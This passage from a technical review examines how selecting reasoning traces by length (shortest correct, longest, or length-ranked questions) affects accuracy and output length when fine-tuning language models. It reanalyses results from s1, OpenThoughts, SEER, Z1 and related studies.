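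Other results from the project support keeping several traces per question. Guha and colleagues fixed the number of examples at 31,600 and compared one response to each of many questions with 16 responses to each of far fewer. With exact duplicate questions removed, training on 16 responses per question scored 36.2 in science, compared with 35.0 for single responses. In mathematics, single responses did better, 41.7 to 40.1. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), a study of training on long reasoning traces, also varied the number of distinct questions while holding the number of traces constant, and found that question diversity was not the main limit on what students learned. A curator with enough training compute may therefore not have to choose just one trace per question.

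### What the missing answer check changes

QwQ-32B's longest traces are wrong more often than its shortest, so S1-long probably contains more wrong answers than S1-short. Those errors may explain some of S1-long's disadvantage. The shortest-correct rule would remove this difference in errors, which could narrow the gap between short and long traces.

How much it would shrink depends on how much wrong answers harm a student, and the evidence suggests the harm is often small. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* compared students trained on correct and incorrect traces, using two training objectives, and found that correctness was not the main bottleneck either. In OpenThoughts, students trained only on responses that GPT-4o-mini judged correct scored lower in mathematics and science than students trained on randomly chosen responses, but higher in code. In a separate test on 16,000 programming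 examples, Guha and colleagues kept only Python answers that passed unit tests written by GPT-4o-mini. The student trained on these answers scored 36.0 on LiveCodeBench, while one trained on an unfiltered sample scored 38.5.

These checks were imperfect because models that judge answers or write tests for them make mistakes, and filtering out wrong answers also removes the hardest questions. Larger students may benefit more from correct data. When Guha and colleagues trained on an earlier OpenThoughts dataset with and without its answer check, the check lowered the 7B student's average from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised the 32B student's from 62.1 to 64.5. Errors in S1-long may therefore have lowered the 32B student's scores, so its experiments most need repeating with only correct traces.

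The two experiments also differ in how strongly they select. Suppose again that the lengths of a question's $n$ traces are evenly spread over some range. The average position of the $m$ shortest, as a fraction of the way up that range, is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{m+1}{2(n+1)}$$

With the s1 questions, the shortest of ten traces falls on average at the 9th percentile of length and the longest at the 91st, a gap of 82 percentiles. With 8 of 16 traces in OpenThoughts, the shorter half averages the 26th percentile and the longer half the 74th, a gap of 47 before rounding. If accuracy depended on length in the same way in both experiments, OpenThoughts would show a little over half the effect. An effect of about one percentage point with the s1 questions would then be too small to detect in OpenThoughts.

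### The longest of 33

Two studies from 2026 apply a stronger version of the longest rule, but neither includes a shortest set or checks answers first. Yang, Lai and colleagues (*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, 2026) collected 33 traces for each of 5,000 mathematics problems, three from each of 11 teachers. They kept one trace per problem and trained five students. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH500.

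| Student | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 70.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.9 | 27.1 |

The longest traces helped two students and hurt three, for a mean of 44.5 against 44.0. Qwen3-14B gained 2.5 points on AIME 2024 and 5.0 on AIME 2025 but lost 3.8 on MATH500, where the problems are easier.

Because the pool has 11 teachers, keeping the longest trace also favors some teachers over others. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had the longest average traces of the six teachers that Yang and colleagues ranked by length. Students trained on that teacher alone scored within about two points of the longest-trace students in four of the five cases, with Llama the exception. The choice of teacher can affect scores far more than the differences in the table, since Qwen3-14B scored from 54.1 to 77.4 depending on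 which single teacher it learned from. The longest rule may therefore have done well or badly because of which teachers' traces it picked.

In *LARK*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a pool of the same design, with 33 traces for each of 5,000 problems. They trained three small students on either one or three traces per problem and found the longest traces worse on average in all six settings. In the table, the mathematics score is the mean of AIME 2024, AMC and MATH500.

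| Student | Traces kept | Mathematics: random | Mathematics: longest | GPQA: random | GPQA: longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 45.6 | 41.6 | 56.9 | 41.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 51.9 | 47.6 | 59.8 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 14.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 38.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 16.0 | 14.5 | 44.6 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 25.6 | 22.6 | 54.4 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3 | 27.9 | 24.0 | 55.9 | 42.1 |

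The largest losses are on GPQA Diamond, and they may have little to do with science. Yu and colleagues count a question as solved if any of five answers is right. A student that guessed independently among four options each time would solve $1 - 0.75^5$, or 76%, of the questions, more than any student in the table did. Either the students kept repeating the same wrong option or many of their responses contained no answer the grader could read. A student that has learned to write very long traces is more likely to reach the length limit before it answers, so part of the GPQA gap may reflect unfinished responses.

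The mathematics losses are smaller, up to 4.3 points, but they are harder to dismiss because they appear in five of six settings. They also differ from the near-tie that Yang and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-7B. One possible reason is that Yu and colleagues average the training loss within each trace, so a long trace carries no more weight than a short one. As in the other experiments, their error estimates reflect repeated sampling of answers but not differences between training runs.

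Both studies also show that choosing among traces can be worthwhile with a better criterion than length. Yang and colleagues selected traces to which the student assigned low probability overall, but whose individual words ranked high among its predictions. With this rule, the five students scored 51.3 on average, about seven points more than with random choice or the longest traces.

### Comparisons among correct traces

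A direct test of keeping the shortest correct teacher trace would compare it with keeping a random correct trace and the longest correct trace, using the same teacher and questions. Three studies from 2026 come close because they start from successful attempts, but each differs from this design.

*ChainPrune* (2026), a study of redundancy in reasoning, compared short, medium and long correct responses as training material. Longer training responses led to longer outputs, with equal accuracy. One would expect this pattern if an answer check removed the accuracy differences between length rules and left the effect on output length. *ChainPrune* appears to use preference training, in which a model learns to favour a chosen response over a rejected one, so the result may not hold in the same form for SFT.

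When a model learns from its own attempts, whether the shortest or longest correct attempt works better can depend on what else is in the training data. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) pairs correct attempts with wrong ones. Choosing the shortest correct attempt instead of the longest raised the HMMT 2025 score from 42.8 to 45.0 with one method of choosing the wrong attempt, but lowered it by 0.2 points with two others.

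The largest gains come from software agents, which work through a programming task in many steps. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) compared training on ordinary successful attempts with training on shortest-path versions of successful attempts. The table shows each student's share of tasks resolved, average number of steps and total tokens generated.

| Student | Training traces | Tasks resolved | Steps | Tokens |
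|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Ordinary | 33.6% | 74 | 33.0 million |
| 4B | Shortest path | 37.8% | 66 | 25.9 million |
| 30B | Ordinary | 56.4% | 77 | 37.2 million |
| 30B | Shortest path | 59.2% | 69 | 26.3 million |

The smaller student used 22% fewer tokens and the larger 29% fewer, compared with a 5.8% reduction with S1-short. Both students also solved more tasks. But the shortest-path traces come from a procedure that synthesises efficient traces, so the gain can't be attributed to selection by length alone. Wasted steps may also be easier to remove from an agent's trace than detours from a mathematical one, since opening an irrelevant file doesn't contribute to the final fix.

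Curators who choose the shortest correct trace soon gain little from drawing more samples. *ChainPrune* found that hundreds of samples per question reduced length only marginally. Similarly, in the even-spacing calculation, going from ten correct traces to 100 moves the shortest from 9% to 1% of the way up the range, but the teacher has to generate ten times as much.

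## What happens when a model trains on its own shortest correct answers?

A reasoning model that trains on its own shortest correct traces typically writes about 10% less and answers about as many questions correctly. Larger reductions in length are possible but can lower accuracy. In one experiment, this training cut a model's output by more than half, and its score on hard mathematics fell from 56% to 20%. The model can already solve the training questions, since it wrote the correct traces itself, so the data can teach it little except to produce its shorter solutions more often.

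### One round on Qwen3-8B

*Correct, Concise and Complete* uses this kind of self-training as a warm-up for reinforcement learning and reports the warm-up's results separately. Qwen3-8B answered each of 13,000 mathematics problems eight times, then trained for two passes on its shortest correct response to each problem. The table includes results on CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and LongBench v2 (questions about long documents).

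| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 83.5% | 84.0% | 1,130 | 939 | 17% |
| MATH500 | 93.6% | 94.0% | 4,837 | 4,292 | 11% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.5% | 55.8% | 7,284 | 6,459 | 11% |
| AIME 2024 | 75.5% | 75.9% | 14,191 | 12,381 | 13% |
| AIME 2025 | 68.5% | 66.1% | 17,402 | 16,058 | 8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 73.1% | 72.5% | 10,261 | 9,708 | 5% |
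| LongBench v2 | 39.7% | 39.5% | 2,980 | 2,915 | 2% |
| Average | 69.9% | 69.7% | 8,298 | 7,536 | 9% |

Accuracy fell by 2.4 points on AIME 2025, the benchmark with the longest responses, and changed by less than a point on every other benchmark. With 64 answers per problem, the standard error of the drop is at most 1.6 points, so it may be real, though AIME 2024 shows no such loss. Responses shortened least on code and long documents, probably because the training problems were all mathematical.

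The same study also tried training on traces not selected by length. It left the traces unchanged and deleted only the summary that the model writes between its trace and its final answer. This reduced the average to 7,475 tokens, with 70.1% accuracy, so choosing the shortest of eight traces saved no more tokens than removing the summary.

### Why the model moves so little

A model's own samples give it little to learn. Write $p_\theta(y \mid q)$ for the probability that the model gives response $y$ to question $q$, and $\nabla_\theta$ for the gradient, the direction in which the parameters would have to change to raise a quantity. Averaged over the model's own responses, the push from SFT is

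$$\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid q)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid q) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid q) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

When a model trains on many of its own unfiltered samples, the updates from individual samples cancel out. (This is exact only for the first update, with a loss summed over tokens.) If only the shortest correct answers are kept, the change in the model therefore comes from that selection. Updates from another model's traces don't cancel in this way, so they move the student towards the teacher's vocabulary, layout and habits as well as its length.

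The strength of the selection can be calculated in a simple case. Suppose all $n$ samples are correct and differ in length, and let $u$ be the share of the model's responses to this question that are longer than $y$. If $y$ is among the samples, it is the shortest when the other $n-1$ are all longer, which has probability $u^{n-1}$. Any of the $n$ samples could be $y$, so selection makes $y$ appear $n u^{n-1}$ times as often as before. No response becomes more than $n$ times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected responses gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

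$$D = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is 1.2 for eight samples, 1.8 for 16 and 3.2 for 64, however long the traces are. By comparison, if another model's traces had an average log-probability per token 0.1 lower under the student than under the model that wrote them, the divergence over a 5,000-token trace would be 500.

*Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's own short solutions with solutions from other sources. It uses five small models that write brief step-by-step solutions instead of long reasoning traces, so MATH500 is hard for them. The table gives averages over the five models.

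| Training solutions | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 78.1% | 242 | 46.4% | 480 |
| Own, shortest correct of 16 | 77.1% | 214 | 47.6% | 433 |
| Own, with concise examples in the prompt | 75.9% | 153 | 47.4% | 364 |
| Written by GPT-4o | 76.4% | 156 | 40.4% | 400 |
| Written by people | 65.7% | 128 | 33.9% | 244 |

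For the third row, Munkhbat and colleagues showed the models eight concise GPT-4o solutions before each training question and sampled 16 answers. They added 16 ordinary samples per question, kept the shortest correct solution from the combined set, and trained the models on these solutions without the examples. On GSM8K, the resulting models matched those trained on GPT-4o's solutions in length and nearly matched them in accuracy. On the harder MATH500, they wrote shorter solutions and scored seven points higher. Apparently, a model can learn from another model's short solutions with little loss of accuracy on easy problems, but it does better on hard problems when trained on its own.

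### More samples or more rounds

As with teacher traces, drawing more samples soon shortens the selected solutions only slightly, which limits how far length can fall in one round. Munkhbat and colleagues found that the length of the selected solutions fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples. Putting eight human-written examples in the prompt shortened solutions more than choosing the shortest of 256 samples.

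In theory, repeating the procedure should require fewer samples than a single larger round. Let $S(x)$ be the chance that a response is longer than $x$ tokens. The shortest of $n$ responses is longer than $x$ with probability $S(x)^n$. If the model learned to reproduce the selected responses perfectly, a second round would lower this probability from $S(x)^n$ to $S(x)^{n^2}$. Two rounds of eight samples would then produce the same length distribution as one round of 64, using 16 samples per question instead of 64.

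Models don't learn as perfectly as the calculation above assumes. Munkhbat and colleagues also ran Rational Metareasoning, an earlier method that repeats the sampling and training and scores solutions for both usefulness and brevity. Four rounds of four samples shortened output by 15% on GSM8K and 9% on MATH500, compared with 13% and 10% for one round of 16. By the calculation, the four rounds should have matched training on the shortest of 256 samples, although the comparison is loose because this method doesn't score solutions on length alone.

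Outputs can shrink much more when fresh samples are drawn from the model throughout training. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average output fell from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while its accuracy rose to 59.9%. A 7-billion-parameter model's output fell by about 70%. These gains come from a whole training procedure, so they can't be attributed to one round of selection.

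### When the output collapses

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, greatly shortened responses using a single set of samples, but accuracy fell sharply. They sampled eight responses to each of 3,200 mathematics questions from both R1-Distill-7B and its 1.5B counterpart, then fine-tuned each model on its own shortest correct responses. They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), training each model to prefer the shortest correct response to the longest correct one. The table gives accuracy, with mean tokens in brackets.

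| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 92.6% (1,626) | 93.3% (4,044) | 55.7% (13,173) |
| 7B, SFT on shortest | 87.9% (440) | 78.2% (1,430) | 20.0% (5,604) |
| 7B, DPO | 87.0% (537) | 90.6% (3,364) | 51.3% (13,162) |
| 1.5B, original | 76.3% (676) | 84.7% (5,310) | 32.0% (16,067) |
| 1.5B, SFT on shortest | 77.6% (508) | 77.8% (3,701) | 24.3% (13,806) |
| 1.5B, DPO | 76.3% (831) | 83.3% (4,479) | 28.7% (15,146) |

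After SFT, the 7B model used 73% fewer tokens on GSM8K and lost 4.7 points of accuracy. On AIME 2024, it used 57% fewer tokens and lost 35.7 points. Stopping the original model at 8,000 tokens would have been better, since it then scored 41.0% on AIME with an average of 6,737 tokens. DPO reduced the 7B model's accuracy less on the two harder benchmarks, but it saved no tokens on AIME.

The result is hard to reconcile with the mild effects on Qwen3-8B, and the choice of model does not explain it. *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also started from R1-Distill-7B. It sampled 16 responses per question and trained only on questions that the model answered correctly every time. SFT lowered the model's MATH500 score from 92.2% to 91.0% and cut tokens by 9%. On GSM8K, it lowered the score by 2.4 points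 and cut tokens by 52%. DPO, with the shortest response chosen and the longest rejected, cut tokens by 33% on MATH500 and 37% on GSM8K without a clear loss of accuracy on either.

The training settings may explain part of the difference. Arora and Zanette tried three learning rates for SFT and chose one that shortened responses substantially, which favours a setting that changes the model a lot. They give test results only for that rate. The shortest samples may also have included direct answers with no reasoning trace. If a model sometimes answers this way, the shortest-correct rule will pick those responses whenever they are right, and the model may learn to stop reasoning. The trained 7B model's 20.0% on AIME is closer to the 13.3% of an ordinary mathematics chat model of the same size than to its own earlier score. Checking the selected responses would show whether this happened.

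The Kimi team also kept the shortest correct of eight responses, but Arora and Zanette note that it penalised length as well when training Kimi k1.5 with reinforcement learning. Length rewards of this kind, which ShorterBetter also uses, are the main alternative to self-training by SFT. Arora and Zanette's own length reward cut the 7B model's AIME tokens by 30% and lowered its score by 2.4 points.

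### Selecting a short trace or shortening a long one

Selection can only choose among the traces a model writes, so if all eight samples check the answer three times, the shortest one will too. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes overthinking within a single response, where a model writes several similar solutions to one question and the later ones contribute less and less.

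A response that contains several solutions can be shortened in at least two ways. The first-correct version ends with the first solution that reaches the right answer. The greedy-diverse version also keeps later solutions that use a different approach, so it removes less text but preserves some of the model's tendency to reconsider a problem. Both versions have been used as preferred responses in preference training. In both, a curator chose where the response ends, whereas the shortest-correct rule selects responses that the model ended itself.

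### A cut-off that ignores outliers

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEER*, add a length limit after the usual selection. Their method keeps the shortest correct trace of three for each question, provided that it is neither empty nor stuck in a loop. It then pools the surviving traces from all questions and drops the longest. If $\lambda_j$ is the length of the trace kept for question $j$ and $m$ is the median of these lengths, the limit is

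$$\lambda_{\max} = m + \alpha \cdot \text{MAD}, \qquad \text{MAD} = \operatorname{median}_j |\lambda_j - m|$$

MAD stands for median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a trace length from the median. The factor $\alpha$ sets how strict the limit is, and Huang and colleagues use $\alpha = 1$.

Suppose the shortest correct traces for nine questions are 600, 700, 800, 900, 1,000, 1,300, 1,500, 4,000 and 12,000 tokens long. The median length is 1,000. The sorted distances from it are 0, 100, 200, 300, 300, 400, 500, 3,000 and 11,000, and their median, the MAD, is 300. With $\alpha = 1$, the limit is 1,300 tokens, which excludes the three longest traces. With $\alpha = 2$, the limit is 1,600 tokens, which excludes only the two longest.

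A limit of one standard deviation above the mean would be about 6,000 tokens here and would keep the 4,000-token trace. If the longest trace had 16,000 tokens instead of 12,000, that limit would rise to about 7,700, but the median and the MAD would not change. This stability helps because a few traces can be many times longer than the rest. The MAD-based limit is strict, though, because half of all traces lie at least one MAD from the median. Setting $\alpha = 1$ therefore removes about a quarter of the traces if the lengths are symmetrical, and more if there is a long upper tail.

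Huang and colleagues tested the two steps separately with R1-Distill-7B on MathQA-Python, a set of math problems that the model answers by writing a program.

| Training data | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.7% | 1,456 |
| One sample, no limit | 73.5% | 1,191 |
| Shortest of three, no limit | 74.5% | 1,177 |
| One sample, $\alpha = 2$ | 74.4% | 1,071 |
| One sample, $\alpha = 1$ | 73.5% | 878 |
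| One sample, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 72.8% | 836 |
| Shortest of three, $\alpha = 1$ | 74.9% | 877 |

Choosing the shortest of three traces made almost no difference to length. (Elsewhere, the paper nearly swaps the figures for the second and third rows, but they differ by only about 1%.) Most of the remaining shortening came from the limit. Each question has only one trace by then, so the limit selects among questions rather than among traces for the same question. SEER's savings are therefore little evidence of what the shortest-correct rule does.

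On APPS, a harder set of programming problems, the full method raised accuracy from 30.8% to 37.5% but saved only 14% of tokens, compared with 40% on MathQA-Python. Some of the savings may come from fewer endless loops. On MathQA-Python, 110 of the original model's 1,883 responses hit the 16,384-token limit, and after training only 30 did. If the averages count these responses at full length, they contribute 957 tokens to the original average and 261 to the new one. That drop of 696 tokens is larger than the total saving of 579, so the responses that finished would not have become shorter on average.

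### Do hard questions lose steps they need?

Hard questions can drop out of the training data before any length rule applies. Of Arora and Zanette's 3,200 questions, the 7B model gave no usable response to about 700, and the 1.5B model gave none to about 1,000. SEER's length limit then removes more hard questions. Huang and colleagues reply that their filter removes traces, not problems, but a question with only one trace left is lost when that trace is removed. Their stronger defense is that accuracy did not fall, though most of their tasks need fairly short traces.

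Munkhbat and colleagues compared choosing the shortest solution to each question with choosing the shortest solutions from the whole pool. Choosing from the whole pool reduced output to 64% of its original length, compared with 71% when choosing one per question. But it also lowered accuracy to 96% of the original, compared with 99%, and for Gemma-2-2B to 76%, compared with 91%. They therefore select within each question, which keeps long solutions to hard problems in the data.

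Choosing the shortest correct trace for each question carries a different risk, because that trace may be a lucky guess. Suppose a model solves a hard problem properly in 10% of its attempts, using 12,000 tokens, and guesses the right answer after 3,000 tokens in another 2%. Guesses then make up a sixth of its correct traces. With eight samples, the shortest correct trace is a guess 23% of the time, and with 64 samples, 73% of the time. So drawing more samples can make the training data for hard problems worse, even though every answer in it is correct.

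There are two practical ways to protect hard questions. Munkhbat and colleagues add ordinary samples to the concise ones, so that a problem with no short correct solution still contributes a longer one. This improved accuracy, and the trained models shortened their answers by 20% to 40% on the two easiest levels of MATH500 and by less on the harder levels. Hong and colleagues instead leave out every question the model sometimes gets wrong, so that it learns brevity only from questions it finds easy. This also avoids most lucky guesses, since a model that is right 16 times out of 16 is unlikely to be guessing. However, the trained model may still shorten its answers to hard questions, because it has to distinguish them from easy ones on its own.

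A model can use shorter reasoning without losing accuracy on hard problems. The 7B model in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* scored 40.0% on AIME 2025, higher than the original model, with an average of 4,039 tokens.

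## Does it help to choose the questions with the longest traces?

In three of the four main experiments, students trained on the questions with the longest traces did better in mathematics than students trained on random questions. The gains are often larger than those from choosing among traces for the same question, but length itself may not be the cause. Questions with long traces also tend to be harder, to come from particular subjects and to supply more training text. Each experiment controls for only some of these differences.

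### One thousand examples from 59,000

Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on four sets of 1,000 examples from the s1 pool, which has one trace per question: a random set, a diverse set sampled evenly across subject areas, the 1,000 longest traces, and s1K, the set chosen by their recipe. They also trained the model on the whole pool. The table gives accuracy in percent, with 95% bootstrap intervals (10,000 resamples of the test questions) in brackets for the difference from s1K in percentage points.

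| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1,000 | 36.7 [−26.7, −3.3] | 90.6 [−4.8, 0.0] | 52.0 [−12.6, 2.5] |
| Diverse 1,000 | 26.7 [−40.0, −10.0] | 91.2 [−4.0, 0.2] | 54.6 [−10.1, 5.1] |
| Longest 1,000 | 33.3 [−36.7, 0.0] | 90.4 [−5.0, −0.2] | 59.6 [−5.1, 10.1] |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 [−13.3, 20.0] | 92.8 [−2.6, 2.2] | 58.1 [−6.6, 8.6] |
| s1K | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |

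On AIME 2024, the student trained on the longest traces solved 10 of the 30 problems, the student trained on random examples solved 11, and the s1K student solved 15. Muennighoff and colleagues describe all three simpler selections as significantly worse than s1K, but the interval for the difference between the longest set and s1K reaches zero on AIME and only just excludes it on MATH500.

The longest set scored highest on GPQA Diamond, 2.0 points above s1K and 7.6 above the random set. The intervals compare each set only with s1K. If the scores of the longest and random sets were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 5 points, so even the 7.6-point lead could be partly due to chance.

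The s1K recipe also favours long traces, so the AIME scores don't show that long traces make poor training data. The recipe first removes every question that either of two Qwen chat models can answer, which leaves about 24,500. It then includes 384 questions directly and draws the other 616 one at a time. For each draw, it picks one of about 50 subject areas at random and ranks the remaining questions in that area by trace length. The longest has weight 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on, so seven draws in eight take one of the three longest. Each area supplies about 12 of the 616, and most of them are near the top of its length ranking.

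Comparing s1K with the longest set therefore largely means comparing two ways of choosing long traces. The longest set takes the longest traces in the whole pool, while s1K removes easy questions and then takes the longest traces within each subject area. s1K did better in mathematics. But it also includes questions from past AIME contests and from GPQA, the same families as two of the benchmarks, which may have helped it for reasons unrelated to length.

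Two features of the pool may have hurt the longest set's results. The pool mixes mathematics with science and other subjects, so selecting by length can leave less competition mathematics in the training data, which would fit the high GPQA score and the low AIME score. The pool also contains wrong answers, and the longest set probably has more of them than the random set.

Training on the full pool produced about the same score as training on s1K but took 394 GPU hours instead of 7, so selection in this case saved computation without improving the score.

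### Long and short traces in a mathematics pool

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *SELECT2REASON*, tested choosing the longest traces on a pool without either of these problems. They started from OpenR1-Math-220k, a collection of mathematics problems with traces by DeepSeek-R1, and kept the roughly 196,000 examples with correct answers. They took the longest, middle and shortest 2%, 5% and 10% of these by trace length (about 3,900, 9,800 and 19,600 examples) and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a chat model specialised in mathematics, on each subset.

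At every size, the longest traces gave the best results on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, followed by the middle-length ones and then the shortest. The shortest traces barely improved the model on AIME 2024 and made it worse on the other two benchmarks. More data improved the students trained on long or middle-length traces, but those trained on the shortest stayed close to the original model or below it.

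Some of the shortest examples are poor for teaching reasoning. One asks for the sum of 6 and 4 and then adds 30. Another has a proper question but an empty trace, with the whole solution in the visible answer. A student trained on many such examples may learn to skip its reasoning. The result is therefore weak evidence about the shortest-correct rule, which doesn't choose among questions. A curator could also remove trivial questions and empty traces without selecting the questions with the longest traces.

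A comparison with random selection is more informative because it shows whether long traces help or short ones merely do harm. The next table gives the percentage accuracy of students trained on a tenth of the pool, a student trained on the whole pool, and the original model. The difficulty rule uses a language model that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned to recognise questions the original model couldn't solve. This language model is given only the question, not the trace.

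| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.0 | 10.6 | 55.8 | 39.4 |
| Random 10% | 33.1 | 26.7 | 75.3 | 51.0 |
| Longest 10% | 42.5 | 31.2 | 80.5 | 53.5 |
| Most difficult 10% | 41.0 | 31.2 | 78.7 | 53.0 |
| Length and difficulty, 10% | 43.3 | 33.5 | 80.8 | 54.8 |
| Whole pool | 46.5 | 35.2 | 81.6 | 56.0 |

The longest tenth beat the random tenth by 9.4 points on AIME 2024, 4.5 on AIME 2025 and 5.2 on AMC 2023. Each competition score averages 16 answers per problem, so the standard error of a difference is at most 3.2 points on either AIME and 2.8 on AMC. The AIME 2024 gain is about three times that limit. The other two gains are less certain, but the longest tenth scored higher on all three competitions and also on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems.

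Choosing questions by difficulty achieves most of this gain. Averaged over the three competitions, the longest rule scored 6.4 points above random choice, and the difficulty rule scored 5.3 above it. The two rules probably select many of the same questions, since hard questions tend to have long traces, so we can't tell from these scores whether the gain comes from the difficulty of the questions or the length of the traces.

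The combined rule orders examples by a weighted average of their two ranks:

$$\text{joint rank} = w \cdot \text{difficulty rank} + (1-w) \cdot \text{length rank}$$

This is the longest rule when $w = 0$ and the difficulty rule when $w = 1$. Yang and colleagues tried five values and got the best results with $w = 0.25$, which gives length three times the weight of difficulty. The combination beat length alone by 0.8, 2.3 and 0.3 points on the three competitions, so adding a difficulty score helps little once the examples are ranked by length. These margins are also slightly inflated, because Yang and colleagues chose $w$ using the same kind of benchmark scores.

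The student trained on all 196,000 examples outscored the one trained on the longest tenth on all four benchmarks in the table, though by only 1.1 points on AMC 2023. On KAOYAN, a test based on Chinese graduate entrance exams, the student trained on the longest tenth scored higher, with 54.8% compared with 38.2% for the one trained on the whole pool.

### When length selects the subject

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a Chinese collection of 110,000 examples that covers general questions as well as mathematics and science. Training on the longest tenth again beat training on a random tenth, by 17.3% to 14.0% on AIME 2025 and 65.6% to 62.0% on AMC 2023. This time it also beat training on the whole pool, which gave 15.8% and 63.3%.

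In a collection like this, ranking by length partly sorts examples by subject. The trace for a three-part problem about number sequences is about 13 times as long as the trace for a question about the colour of mung bean porridge. Keeping the longest traces will therefore select many problems like the first and few like the second, which is useful for training a mathematics model. Removing the non-mathematical questions might have a similar effect.

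But length is only a rough guide to a question's subject. The trace about porridge is longer than the one for an arithmetic problem about saving up for a video game, so a length threshold between the two would keep the porridge question and drop the arithmetic problem.

### Equal amounts of training text

Both of these projects compare subsets with equal numbers of examples, so the subsets of long examples contain more text. In *Z1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025) held the amount of text constant. They started with 107,000 programming questions with traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of QwQ-32B. They built one subset by adding the longest examples until it reached 74 million tokens, and another by adding the shortest until it reached the same total. A random subset of 64,000 examples also contains 74 million tokens, so it is a good baseline.

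They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a chat model specialised in programming, on each subset. The table gives accuracy in percent, with average thinking tokens in brackets.

| | Longest first | Random | Shortest first | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 33,000 | 64,000 | 90,000 | 107,000 |
| Training tokens | 74 million | 74 million | 74 million | 124 million |
| Mean trace length | 2,216 | 1,156 | 807 | 1,159 |
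| GPQA Diamond | 42.4 (2,695) | 41.9 (2,241) | 39.4 (1,979) | 47.5 (2,470) |
| LiveCodeBench | 32.7 (927) | 34.1 (811) | 34.1 (763) | 35.3 (866) |
| MATH500 | 77.2 (1,229) | 74.4 (1,118) | 73.8 (1,030) | 76.4 (1,185) |
| Average | 50.8 (1,617) | 50.1 (1,390) | 49.1 (1,257) | 53.1 (1,507) |

The student trained on the longest examples used the most thinking tokens on every benchmark, and the one trained on the shortest used the fewest. The difference between these two averaged 29%, although their training traces differed in length by a factor of 2.7. A limit of about 4,096 thinking tokens at test time may have hidden part of the effect, especially on GPQA Diamond, where average token use was highest.

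The student trained on the longest subset averaged only 1.7 points higher than the one trained on the shortest subset and 0.7 higher than the one trained on the random subset. Yu and colleagues take this lead as evidence that trace length matters. But the same student scored lowest on LiveCodeBench, the only benchmark here that matches the programming questions in the training data. Each student answered each question once, so its GPQA lead over the shortest-subset student amounts to six questions out of 198. Its clearest gain is on MATH500, where it solved 17 more of the 500 problems than the shortest-subset student.

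The longest and shortest subsets also have many examples in common. Their sizes add up to 123,000, but the pool has only 107,000 examples, so at least 16,000 appear in both, about half of the longest subset. The shortest subset makes up 84% of the pool, so it resembles the whole pool without its longest examples more than a set of unusually short ones. Comparing two subsets without this overlap might have shown larger differences in both accuracy and thinking time.

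Holding the total text constant also makes the number of questions differ. The longest subset has about a third as many questions as the shortest and half as many as the random one. Its similar score could mean that long examples are worth more per question, or that the number of questions matters little at this scale. A second random subset, with 16,000 examples and 19 million tokens, averaged 48.5%, so quadrupling the random data added only 1.6 points, about as much as the longest subset's lead over the shortest.

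### Length measured with another model

OpenThoughts offers the strongest evidence that a length rule can find good questions. Guha and colleagues ranked questions by the length of an OpenAI chat model's responses. DeepSeek-R1 generated the training traces separately, so any benefit has to come from the questions.

The table compares versions of the student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each trained on 31,600 examples. The main figure is the average over the project's eight benchmarks, and the average in brackets covers only the benchmarks that match the subject of the training questions.

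| Questions kept | Mathematics | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest responses from GPT-4.1-mini | 41.9 (66.0) | 35.9 (50.9) | 40.5 (26.8) |
| Longest responses from GPT-4.1-nano | 39.4 (64.5) | 35.6 (50.2) | 42.2 (26.6) |
| Longest responses from GPT-4o-mini | 6.8 (10.2) | 34.9 (44.3) | 40.8 (25.6) |
| Rated hardest by GPT-4o-mini | 35.5 (59.3) | 33.5 (46.4) | 43.0 (27.7) |
| Random | 35.2 (56.6) | 33.8 (44.6) | 39.7 (28.6) |

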